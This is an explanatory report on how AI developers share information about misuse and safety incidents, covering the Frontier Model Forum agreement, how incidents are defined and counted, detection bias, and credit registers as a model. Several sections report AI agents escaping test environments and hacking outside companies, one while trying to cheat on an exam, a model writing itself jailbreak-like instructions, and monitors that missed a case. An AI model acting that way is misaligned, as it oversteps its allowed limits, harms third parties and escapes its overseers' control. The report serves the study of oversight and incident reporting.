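# Information sharing among AI developers about misuse and safety incidents

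## What AI developers share now

Companies that build advanced AI systems keep records of people who try to use the systems for harm, and of systems that do harm or overstep their limits on their own. Information sharing among AI developers means passing some of this information to rival companies, so that one firm's discovery of an attacker or a fault can protect the others. The leading US developers have had a formal agreement to do this only since March 2025, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Under it, they exchange mostly technical information, such as ways to get around a model's safeguards or signs of an attacker.

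Sharing would help AI developers because each one sees only its own users and models. If a developer bans someone for trying to write ransomware, that person can open an account with a competitor the same day, and the competitor will not know about the earlier attempt. Developers also have reasons not to share. The records contain customers' private conversations, a list of failures would interest competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers, and company lawyers worry that exchanging information with rivals could raise antitrust problems.

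Disclosure can also harm the developer whose model is affected. In 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable 5, and the government responded by placing export controls on the model, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (CVSS is the standard severity score for software flaws). Anthropic has since resumed selling the model worldwide. Both companies belong to the Forum, so the episode may affect how openly members discuss their own models' weaknesses.

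### Misuse attempts and safety incidents

A misuse attempt is a user's effort to get an AI system to help with something harmful or forbidden, whether or not the effort succeeds. In June 2026, the Forum's executive director told a US House of Representatives committee about groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea that had used AI agents to scout targets and steal data, and about unsophisticated criminals who had made and sold AI-generated ransomware (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

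A safety incident occurs when an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits set for it, with or without a malicious user. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) recounts that on July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam.

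Misuse attempts and safety incidents overlap when a user gets past the safeguards and the model then does damage. Companies tend to find attempts in user traffic, and incidents by reviewing what a model did, sometimes late. A near miss is an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have done so, such as a test environment left open to the internet that no model happened to leave.

### Three levels of sharing

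On July 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked into outside organisations. The models were doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve hidden text.

| Level | What a developer passes on | In the Anthropic case | In a case of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The underlying records | Transcripts of the test runs | A user's conversations and account file |
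| Technical indicators | A detail that lets others find or block the same thing | The fault that let the models reach the internet | A jailbreak, or the identifier of a suspect account |
| Aggregate counts | A figure that goes into a total over several developers | The number of break-ins, and of runs reviewed | The number of attempts to get help with ransomware in a quarter |

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. An aggregate count is a total across developers, meant to hide each one's figure. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,000 runs would be one company's contribution to such a count.

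Sharing raw data would let a rival's investigators check everything, but it would expose customers and trade secrets. An indicator reveals far less and is the most useful thing to have during an incident. Six days after Anthropic's announcement, Meta disclosed that one of its models had also reached the internet during a security test and hacked another company. Irregular, the start-up that ran the test, told the Associated Press that the cause was a test-environment issue Anthropic had already disclosed. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, again in tests that Irregular ran. Each developer would have known what to look for if it had promptly received a description of the fault. Developers and outsiders would have learned from a count of incidents that several companies had the problem, but not what caused it.

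### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made the first broad promise to share information in July 2023, as part of eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The second commitment was to share information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous or emerging capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies did so.

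In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether companies had kept their commitments, using what the companies themselves had published up to the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence on each. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average company met 53% of the indicators.

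Four indicators dealt with information sharing. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum or mechanism, which took little effort to earn because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Fewer companies scored on the three indicators of actual sharing: nine (56.3%) showed evidence of sharing with other companies, seven (43.8%) belonged to a forum that shared information about risks, and two (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, shared non-public information with government. Without the consortium point, the companies earned 18 of a possible 48 points.

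A company that shared information in confidence and published nothing about it scored zero, although one would expect rivals to share confidentially. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without leaving public evidence. Their scores therefore measure what an outsider could verify, which was little. The scores also cover only the period up to three months before the Forum's agreement.

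### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, with a mandate that included secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still the only members when Meserole testified in June 2026, and all six were party to the sharing agreement. xAI, the chip-maker Nvidia and the Chinese developers were outside it.

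The Forum spent about a year working out scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers before it published *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* on March 28, 2025. It had already tried something more modest. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and OpenAI its reports on malicious users, the Forum helped to alert researchers at the other firms. The agreement itself is voluntary, and at the outset only members could take part. It covers three categories of information:

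- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from).
- Threats, which the Forum defines as threats of unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them. Examples are potential attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The examples include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models acting autonomously.

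The Forum's standing page on the mechanism, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists the same three categories, which sort information by weakness, attacker and ability. No category covers incidents themselves, so a safety incident qualifies for sharing only if it reveals something that fits one of the three, such as an exploitable flaw or an unexpected degree of autonomy. Much everyday misuse probably falls outside all of them. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a romance scam is not trying to break into the model, and one scam is not the large-scale harm that the agreement is meant to address.

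Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's issue brief of May 12, 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards, monitoring for abuse, finding vulnerabilities in their own systems, safety research, internal safety policy, and safety-specific work on model development. Under the last of these, a company may, for example, generate synthetic training data to close a known safety gap, though the same data could conceivably also improve its product. Because the agreement limits each use to safety, a company can share a finding with less fear of helping a competitor commercially.

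*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, was the Forum's first account of what had been shared through the channel. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

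In the May brief, the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and credited the sharing with concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it named no improvements and gave no figures. The two documents do not disclose how many items members exchanged, how much each member contributed, how quickly warnings reached other members, or how many attacks were stopped as a result. Some of this secrecy is reasonable because publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers, but the Forum could publish the number exchanged in a year without that risk. So far, the evidence that the channel works comes only from the Forum, which runs it.

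The lack of numbers also follows from the Forum's view of what sharing is for. Meserole urged Congress to focus on "signal rather than volume", so that important warnings are not lost in technical detail. That is good advice for an engineer fixing a vulnerability, but it is less useful to someone who needs to know whether attempts to get help with a bioweapon doubled last year, since answering that requires a count of the attempts.

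The brief also distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a public authority, often because it is required to. The Forum considers voluntary channels better suited to near misses and other early warnings, and it cautions that companies will hold back if joining an exchange exposes them to reporting duties. Two days later, in slides of the same title for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum stated that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

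### Sharing about copied models

In April 2026, Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* that the three companies had begun to use the Forum for a more commercial purpose. They were sharing information about rivals, chiefly in China, that copied their models through distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a cheaper "student" model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but they call it adversarial when an outsider does it at scale against their terms of service. The newspaper relied largely on unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

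The companies wanted to detect the copying, identify who was behind it and stop it. Meserole made a safety argument for this to Congress, saying that the student model acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and that once someone releases the student openly, anyone can use it unchecked. The companies also have a financial motive. An anonymous source told the Hindustan Times that US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year.

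Developers' self-interest and safety coincide more closely on copying than on anything else they might share information about, which may be why three competitors managed to do so. Competition authorities also have the most reason to scrutinize this sharing, because the companies are acting together against firms that undercut them on price. The participants were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed, so they kept the sharing limited. The three companies have noted that the volume of large-scale data requests gives a measure of how common copying attacks are, but they have not shown how much Chinese models depend on them.

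### The Hugging Face incident and after

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported an intrusion into its data-processing systems and suspected an AI agent acting on its own. On July 21 OpenAI announced that the agent was one of its systems. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reports that a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity exam. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press, and they ran with reduced guardrails because OpenAI believed the environment was sealed. Until then developers had mostly shared information about what outsiders might do to or with a model, but in this case a developer's own system attacked another company with no malicious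 user involved. Within weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins of their own.

On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations led by Nvidia, published plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an exchange to which organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would notify anyone affected, look for recurring control failures, and publish defensive guidance, reusable tests and detection rules. No single vendor could control its findings.

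Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that the near misses would be the most valuable part, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. Finding recurring failures would also require some kind of tally, which the draft principles do not promise to publish. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, invited comments on the proposal in August, according to ITmedia's *「AIエージェントはモデルだけじゃない」 NVIDIAらが説く“エージェント防御”の勘所と共有の仕組み* (2026). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face had worked with the foundation on the first draft. ITmedia names Amazon and Microsoft among the alliance's members, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Without those three, the exchange would miss many of the incidents that prompted it.

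Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A Chinese summary of that report, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the body would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and that its founders had not settled who could join. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called that month for "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety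 standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta, a member of the existing Forum, would therefore be outside the new body, at least at first.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. US federal agencies have used the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI since an executive order issued that day. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and agreed to meet regularly on standards. The article mentions no obligation to exchange records or to count anything.

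The most practical recent step is a shared scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. The Forum released version 1.0 in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* and is taking comments until December 21, 2026. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how wide a range of tasks it opens, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily an attacker can find it. Anthropic had earlier drafted a scale with nearly the same four axes and five severity levels, each several times more serious than the one below.

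Companies need such a scale before they can compare counts, because two companies' totals of "critical" jailbreaks are comparable only if both use the word the same way. The Forum has not yet established that different assessors reach similar ratings, but it plans to test this. Ratings are also hard to compare over time. In one of Anthropic's worked examples, a jailbreak leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak rates as serious at that date, when no other tool could find the flaw, and as zero today, when every scanner can, even though the model behaves identically in both cases.

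### No pooled count

As of early December 2026, no publicly known scheme pools counts of misuse attempts or safety incidents across AI developers. The Forum's catalogue, *Publications*, lists issue briefs, technical reports and testimony, but no statistics on what members have seen or exchanged. When the Linux Foundation introduced the Shared AI Findings Exchange in August, it said there was "no broadly adopted community framework" for sharing AI operational failures in confidence, as quoted by Muncaster. The Forum's members may keep a private tally, but nobody has announced one.

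The remaining way to count incidents is to add up press reports, which gives an unreliable total. The Associated Press timeline lists eight victims of hacking by AI models in disclosures made between July 21 and September 18: Hugging Face, three organisations hacked by Anthropic's models, one company by Meta's and three by Google's. Only Anthropic's figure comes with a number of runs to compare it with. Google confirmed its three after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. By the end of September, Infosecurity Magazine put Anthropic's cases at four. The timeline names none of the victims except Hugging Face, so two developers' models may have broken into the same company in tests run by the same contractor, which would mean there were fewer than eight separate victims.

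## Deciding what to count

According to the Associated Press timeline, AI models hacked eight outside victims in the summer of 2026. On September 26, Axios put the number of incidents under investigation in the tens of thousands. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who said OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which frontier models took steps an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Yet four developers published accounts of only about 30 incidents between July and October, according to Parnes (2026) in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Parnes's own tally includes more than 80 incidents.

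All of these totals could be correct. The Axios figure includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and behaviour in the companies' own tests as well as in the real world. Some of those tests were designed to make a model misbehave. The episodes range from hijacking a website to a model prompting itself, and most are not known to have harmed anyone. The 30 are only the incidents that developers chose to describe in public. If members of a sharing scheme reported how many safety incidents they had last quarter without agreeing on a definition, they might count different things, and adding their answers would not produce a meaningful total.

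### Requests, accounts and actors

Someone who wants ransomware might send forty requests in six conversations from two accounts. A developer could record that as forty attempts, six, two or one, depending on whether it counts requests, conversations, accounts or actors. Counting requests shows how much the safeguards have to handle, while counting actors shows how many people or groups are attempting misuse.

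The amount of misuse counted can vary enormously with the unit chosen. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reports that between May and July 2026, Anthropic detected more than 151 million interactions meant to copy its models, from over 3,500 accounts that it classed as fraudulent. That is about 43,000 interactions per account, and the company attributed such copying to seven Chinese laboratories. If a scheme combined all misuse into one total of requests, a single campaign like this would far outnumber all attempts at ransomware or fraud. A scheme therefore needs to count each kind of misuse separately, whatever unit it uses.

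Incidents are also hard to count. Anthropic has now found four break-ins by its models, one more than it announced in July. These happened over seven test runs, but Anthropic counts four incidents because four of the runs were of the same exercise and attacked the same company. In another of the four incidents, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. That could count as one incident, one company or 15 systems. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, an unreleased OpenAI model wrote itself jailbreak-like instructions in 27 summaries, which OpenAI counted as a single incident. OpenAI has also counted by organisation. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports how many organisations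 OpenAI has notified about unauthorised activity by its agents.

For misuse, the account is probably the most practical unit, because developers already ban accounts and can count them without identifying who is behind each one. But a person with five accounts counts five times, and a person who opens accounts with three developers counts at least three times unless the scheme can match users across companies. For incidents, a scheme could group runs that share a cause and a victim, as Anthropic did, and also record the number of runs.

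### Success and severity

Attempts at misuse need to be counted separately from successes. If a developer improves its safeguards, successes should fall while attempts stay the same, and a combined figure would hide the improvement. A reporting scheme also needs to define success, because a developer can usually see that its model wrote working malware but often can't see whether anyone used it.

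Every total also depends on a severity cut-off, stated or not. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". That leaves open how many milder incidents there were, and counting them could have produced a much larger total.

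Companies set these cut-offs on their own scales. OpenAI labelled two of the incidents in Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) "critical". Anthropic gives people who misuse its models in cyberattacks a risk score out of 100. For *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the company analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

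Anthropic considers this consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, and it may well be. But the 832 accounts were only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the share could also have risen because investigators were documenting serious cases better. The rise is also a change in the mix of attackers and doesn't show whether their number grew. A severity scale based on the number of techniques would barely separate the least skilled attackers, who used about 16 distinct techniques on average, from the most skilled, who used about 20. The dangerous attackers stood out for how much of an attack they had arranged for the model to carry out by itself.

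Published case studies show what misuse is possible but not how often it happens, so they can't replace a count. For example, Anthropic says the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are the most notable and novel it has found, and not typical misuse.

### When it happened and when someone noticed

Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, and the company found it in August. The other three took place in April or later, and Anthropic found them on July 24, the day after it began looking. Neither of the two victims it had reached by the end of July had noticed anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A total for the first quarter of 2026, compiled in April, would therefore have shown no break-ins by Anthropic's models, when there had been one.

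A scheme can date incidents by discovery or by occurrence. Counts by discovery date never need revising, but they jump whenever somebody starts searching. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so a count by discovery would show a burst of incidents in July that mostly reflected increased attention. Counts by occurrence date show the trend more accurately, provided that members go back and correct old quarters. Recording both dates takes little work and lets the collector, the body that receives members' reports, see how long detection takes.

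Early figures are also likely to over-represent simple cases. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI has introduced a process for its own disclosures under which it publishes incidents that are ready within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complicated cases, which are often the ones outsiders most need to know about, can take longer, especially if they involve other organisations.

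### The denominator

A rate is a count divided by the number of occasions on which the event could have happened. Anthropic's July review found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The later search brought the total to seven runs in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000, although the models had behaved no better. The larger set included many non-cyber evaluations, training exercises and logs of subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts), and much of this material gave a model no reason to attack anything. The July denominator was more informative because it covered only cybersecurity runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, though it turned out to have missed some of those runs.

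A rate can mislead in the other direction when it is measured in situations unusually likely to provoke the behavior. Mills reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5% of runs in adversarial experiments where it could not solve the task without escaping. That figure can be used to compare models on the same test, but not to estimate how often the model would try to escape in ordinary work. It also helps explain the Axios total. The big developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and at 1.5% a company would reach 10,000 escape attempts after about 670,000 runs, without involving any customers.

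For misuse, the natural denominators are conversations or active accounts. Developers could report attempts per million conversations, listing automated traffic separately because one program can open more conversations in an hour than a person does in a year.

### The official definitions

On October 16, 2026, three US agencies published definitions that a scheme could borrow for part of its work. They were NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the definitions form part of a voluntary document on handling incidents while training and evaluating AI. As the National Law Review sets them out:

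- An SI control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The measures may be explicit or implicit, and their purpose must be to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.
- An SI control near-miss is an event that stops short of this, although the risk of an incident was imminent or could reasonably have been foreseen.

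An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and actions by a backdoored model, which someone has built to misbehave when triggered. A control incident has an AI system as its source, while an ordinary cybersecurity incident has a computer system as its target, so an agent that breaks into another company's computers causes both.

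The table applies the definitions to some typical events. The agencies give unauthorised payments as one of their examples, and the other rows are based on a plain reading of the text.

| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment and hacks a company | Yes | Nobody directed it to |
| An agent makes a payment that nobody authorised | Yes | It went beyond its task |
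| An agent tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it | Probably a near miss | An escape was foreseeable |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak files | No | An attacker directed it |
| A user talks a model into writing ransomware | No | The user directed it |
| A chatbot gives dangerously wrong medical advice | No | It overrode no control |

The definitions therefore leave out misuse and harm from plain error. They also come from a document with a limited purpose. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the guidance is aimed particularly at cutting-edge agents that have not yet been deployed and often have reduced safeguards, although companies that deploy agents can use it too. Two companies could also easily disagree about which actions are "significant".

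The definition also depends on why an agent acted. Anthropic's prompts instructed Claude to break into a machine and put no limits on where it could look, so one could argue that the attacks on real companies were instructed. But Anthropic also told Claude that there was no internet access, which implies that the exercise ended at the edge of the test environment. The agencies' examples also include exploiting a weakness caused by human error, so the break-ins probably qualify. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. But after replaying parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned with a bias towards believing that the internet was simulated. If a company has to settle the cause before it can count an event, the count may be months late. It would be better to first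 report what the agent did, then add the cause when it is known.

NIST may fill some of the gap. It is considering a "Part B" of its incident-response guidance to cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted common report formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents. For now, anyone running a scheme to count misuse attempts has to write their own definition.

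### What companies already publish

Some developers publish enforcement figures, but too few to calculate an industry total. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed what companies had published up to November 2025. It found that Anthropic had published statistics on banned accounts, and that OpenAI had included numbers of accounts and operations in its reports on malicious users. Google had one relevant report, from January 2025. The review found reports from Meta about its social platforms but none about misuse of its frontier models, and it found no misuse reports from xAI.

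Anthropic's figures for banned accounts are the longest series:

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The 2024 figures are from Anthropic (2025) and the latest from Anthropic (2026). Those for late 2025 appear in No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a page that collects companies' disclosures about account bans. Bans rose almost eightfold within half a year, but misuse may not have. In early 2025 Anthropic's page referred only to violations of its usage policy. The current page also mentions its terms of service and its rules on supported regions, so a user may have been banned only for being in an unsupported region. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason.

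In all three periods users appealed about 3.5% of bans, but the share of appeals that succeeded went from about 3% in late 2025 to nearly 11% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic was apparently banning accounts more broadly and making more mistakes. That would account for some of the rise in bans, though the figures do not show how much. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no total for banned accounts, so the two companies cannot be compared.

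Child-safety reports are hard to compare across companies, even though US law requires companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material to report it to one place, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). In the first half of 2026 OpenAI submitted 126,597 reports, 69% more than a year earlier, and Anthropic submitted 15,079. OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or image, and that its total includes supplements to earlier reports. Anthropic does not say whether it counts the same way, and its three listed types of report add up to 254 fewer than its total. OpenAI's total is about eight times Anthropic's, but neither company gives the number of users or uploads alongside these figures, so readers cannot use them to compare rates.

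Anthropic has also changed how it detects abuse images. A 2025 version of its page described only hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The next version added classifiers, which Anthropic says can recognise images that nobody has catalogued. In the first half of 2026, the classifier for new material produced 2,018 reports, 13% of the total. Those reports could have appeared without any change in users' behaviour.

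NCMEC's pooled totals are the closest thing to an aggregate count of AI misuse, and they have the same weakness on a larger scale. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon's scans of AI training data, and these contained nothing that could help identify an offender or a victim. Just over 182,000 involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material, so treating the 1.5 million as a count of offences would overstate them by a factor of about eight. Reports of child sex trafficking rose 323% in a year after a 2024 law required companies to report it. NCMEC considers the new figure a more realistic picture of trafficking that was already happening.

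### Six developers and 1,000 attempts

A simplified example shows how much detection matters. Suppose six developers use the same definition to count attempts at one kind of misuse over one quarter, and they report 420, 260, 150, 90, 50 and 30. The first developer seems to have fourteen times as much misuse as the last.

Now suppose that the first developer detects 70% of attempts and the last only 10%. A reported count is the true number multiplied by the detection rate, so dividing by the rate recovers the true number:

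- First developer: 420 ÷ 0.7 = 600 attempts
- Last developer: 30 ÷ 0.1 = 300 attempts

The first developer has twice as many actual incidents as the last, but dividing by the number of conversations can reverse that order. If the first handles 600 million conversations in the quarter and the last 100 million, the reported rates are 0.7 and 0.3 per million, but the true rates are 1 and 3. The developer with the fewest reports then has three times the misuse rate of the one with the most. This is detection bias, and it arises even when every member reports honestly.

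It also distorts trends. If the first developer improves its detection from 70% to 90%, it will report 540 attempts instead of 420, and the total will rise by 12% with no change in what users do. If attempts at the last developer double from 300 to 600, it will report 60 instead of 30, and the total will rise by 3%, a quarter of the increase caused by better detection.

A developer can estimate its detection rate by running two different detectors over the same traffic. If the first finds 420 misuse attempts, the second finds 300, and 210 appear on both lists, then the first caught 210 of the second's 300, or 70%. If the detectors work independently, the first detector's 420 are about 70% of all attempts, so the true total is about 600. In practice, detectors often miss the same well-disguised attempts, which makes the overlap too large, the estimated detection rate too high and the estimated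 total too low.

Another method is to plant known cases and see how many the monitors catch. Anthropic did something similar by testing monitors on its first three break-ins. Its newest live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers used in one of its coding products would have blocked two of the three. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying case, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation was so persuasive. Detection rates can differ widely by type of case, and an average may be most misleading for the cases that matter most.

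When detection rates are low, small errors in estimating them also change the corrected figure a lot. If the last developer's detection rate is 5% rather than 10%, its true figure is 600 instead of 300. It would be safer to publish reported totals with a range for the true number, and to have members note every change in their detection methods, so that readers can tell whether a rise in reports came from a new classifier or from more attacks.

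### What totals can show, and whether defenders need them

With those precautions, developers can use the totals to learn things that none of them could learn from its own records. They can estimate how common a kind of misuse is. If the six developers handled two billion conversations between them, their 1,000 reports would mean one detected attempt per two million conversations, and each developer could compare its own rate with that base rate. They can also see whether the problem is growing across the industry or only at a company that has just become popular.

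Totals can also reveal users moving between services. Suppose the first developer tightens its safeguards and its count drops from 420 to 220, which looks like a success in its own records. If the total for all six developers is still 1,000, the count for the other five has risen from 580 to 780, most likely because users switched to them. A log of changes in method could rule out the alternative explanation, that the other five all improved their detection in the same quarter.

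For urgent work, a security team has more use for the text of a new jailbreak than for the news that there were 1,000 attempts last quarter. Totals do not stop an attack, and a scheme that produced them would be a mistake if it meant sharing fewer indicators, such as jailbreak texts.

Sharing material and publishing counts do different jobs, and one organisation can do both. NCMEC shares more than 12.1 million hashes of abuse images with 78 companies, which use them to find and remove copies, and it also publishes yearly totals. It counts how many of each company's reports contain too little information to show where an offence took place, and its 2025 report names 12 companies where more than half of reports had this problem. In the early months of 2026, three of the 12 (Amazon's AI service, Grindr and xAI) made significant improvements, and police could use more of their reports. NCMEC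 does not show that the count caused the change. It also had figures for each company, which an anonymous total would not provide.

But even an anonymous total would help the last developer in the example. It filed 30 reports, compared with an average of 167 across the six developers. The group as a whole detected one attempt per two million conversations, and at that rate the developer's 100 million conversations should have produced about 50 reports. Either its users attempt misuse unusually rarely or its detectors are missing attempts, and it can check which without learning anything about a particular rival. Members could also use totals to judge whether sharing indicators helps. If they circulate a jailbreak and successful uses of it do not fall over the following months, the warning came too late, the fixes failed, or attackers had already moved on to something else.

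## How credit registers let rival banks share records

Banks have the same blind spot as AI developers. A firm can borrow from several banks at once, and each bank knows only what the firm owes to it. In many countries, lenders must therefore report their loans to a credit register, a database usually run by the central bank, and they can learn from it how much a borrower owes in total. Italian banks have shared records this way since 1964 while competing for the same customers.

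### One borrower, three banks

Suppose a firm owes 40,000 to Bank A, 25,000 to Bank B and 10,000 to Bank C, or 75,000 in all. The register has a threshold of 20,000, so a bank reports a customer only if that customer owes it at least this much. Each month, four things happen:

1. Bank A and Bank B report the firm. Bank C does not, because 10,000 is below the threshold.
2. Both banks use the same standard form, which asks for the firm's identification code, the type of loan, the amount and any overdue payments.
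3. The central bank matches the two reports to one firm and adds them: 40,000 + 25,000 = 65,000.
4. It tells Bank A and Bank B that the firm's total debt is 65,000, but gives neither bank the other's name.

The National Bank of Romania runs a register much like this one, with a threshold of 20,000 lei. It also collects some details for its own analysis that it doesn't send to lenders.

Bank A can subtract its own loan from the total and see that the firm owes 25,000 elsewhere. Since no bank reports less than 20,000, it can also work out that the 25,000 comes from a single lender. Bank A therefore learns the size of the other loan but not which bank made it. If four banks had reported the firm, Bank A would have learned only the combined total lent by the other three.

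Bank C receives nothing about the firm, because the Romanian monthly report covers only borrowers that the receiving bank has reported. A bank can also look up a potential borrower online, but only with the borrower's consent.

The register omits debts below the threshold, so the total here leaves out 10,000, or 13% of what the firm owes. A firm that borrowed 19,000 from each of four banks would owe 76,000 and not appear in the register.

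Mistakes in matching can do more damage. If Bank B enters the wrong code, the register will show one borrower as two firms with one loan each, and each bank will believe it is the only lender. Romania asks banks for a borrower's name and identification code, and for companies it also asks for the Legal Entity Identifier, an international code. It keeps a separate file of connected borrowers so that banks can treat a parent company and its subsidiary as one risk.

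### Italy's register

In Italy, banks, finance companies, securitisation vehicles (companies that buy loans and fund them by selling securities), funds that invest in loans, and the public lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti must report to the register, according to the Bank of Italy's *The Central Credit Register (CR) made easy*. The reporting threshold is €30,000, or €250 for a bad debt, meaning the debt of a customer the lender considers insolvent. If the firm in the example were Italian and its debts were in euros, only Bank A would report it, and the total Bank A got back would be its own €40,000.

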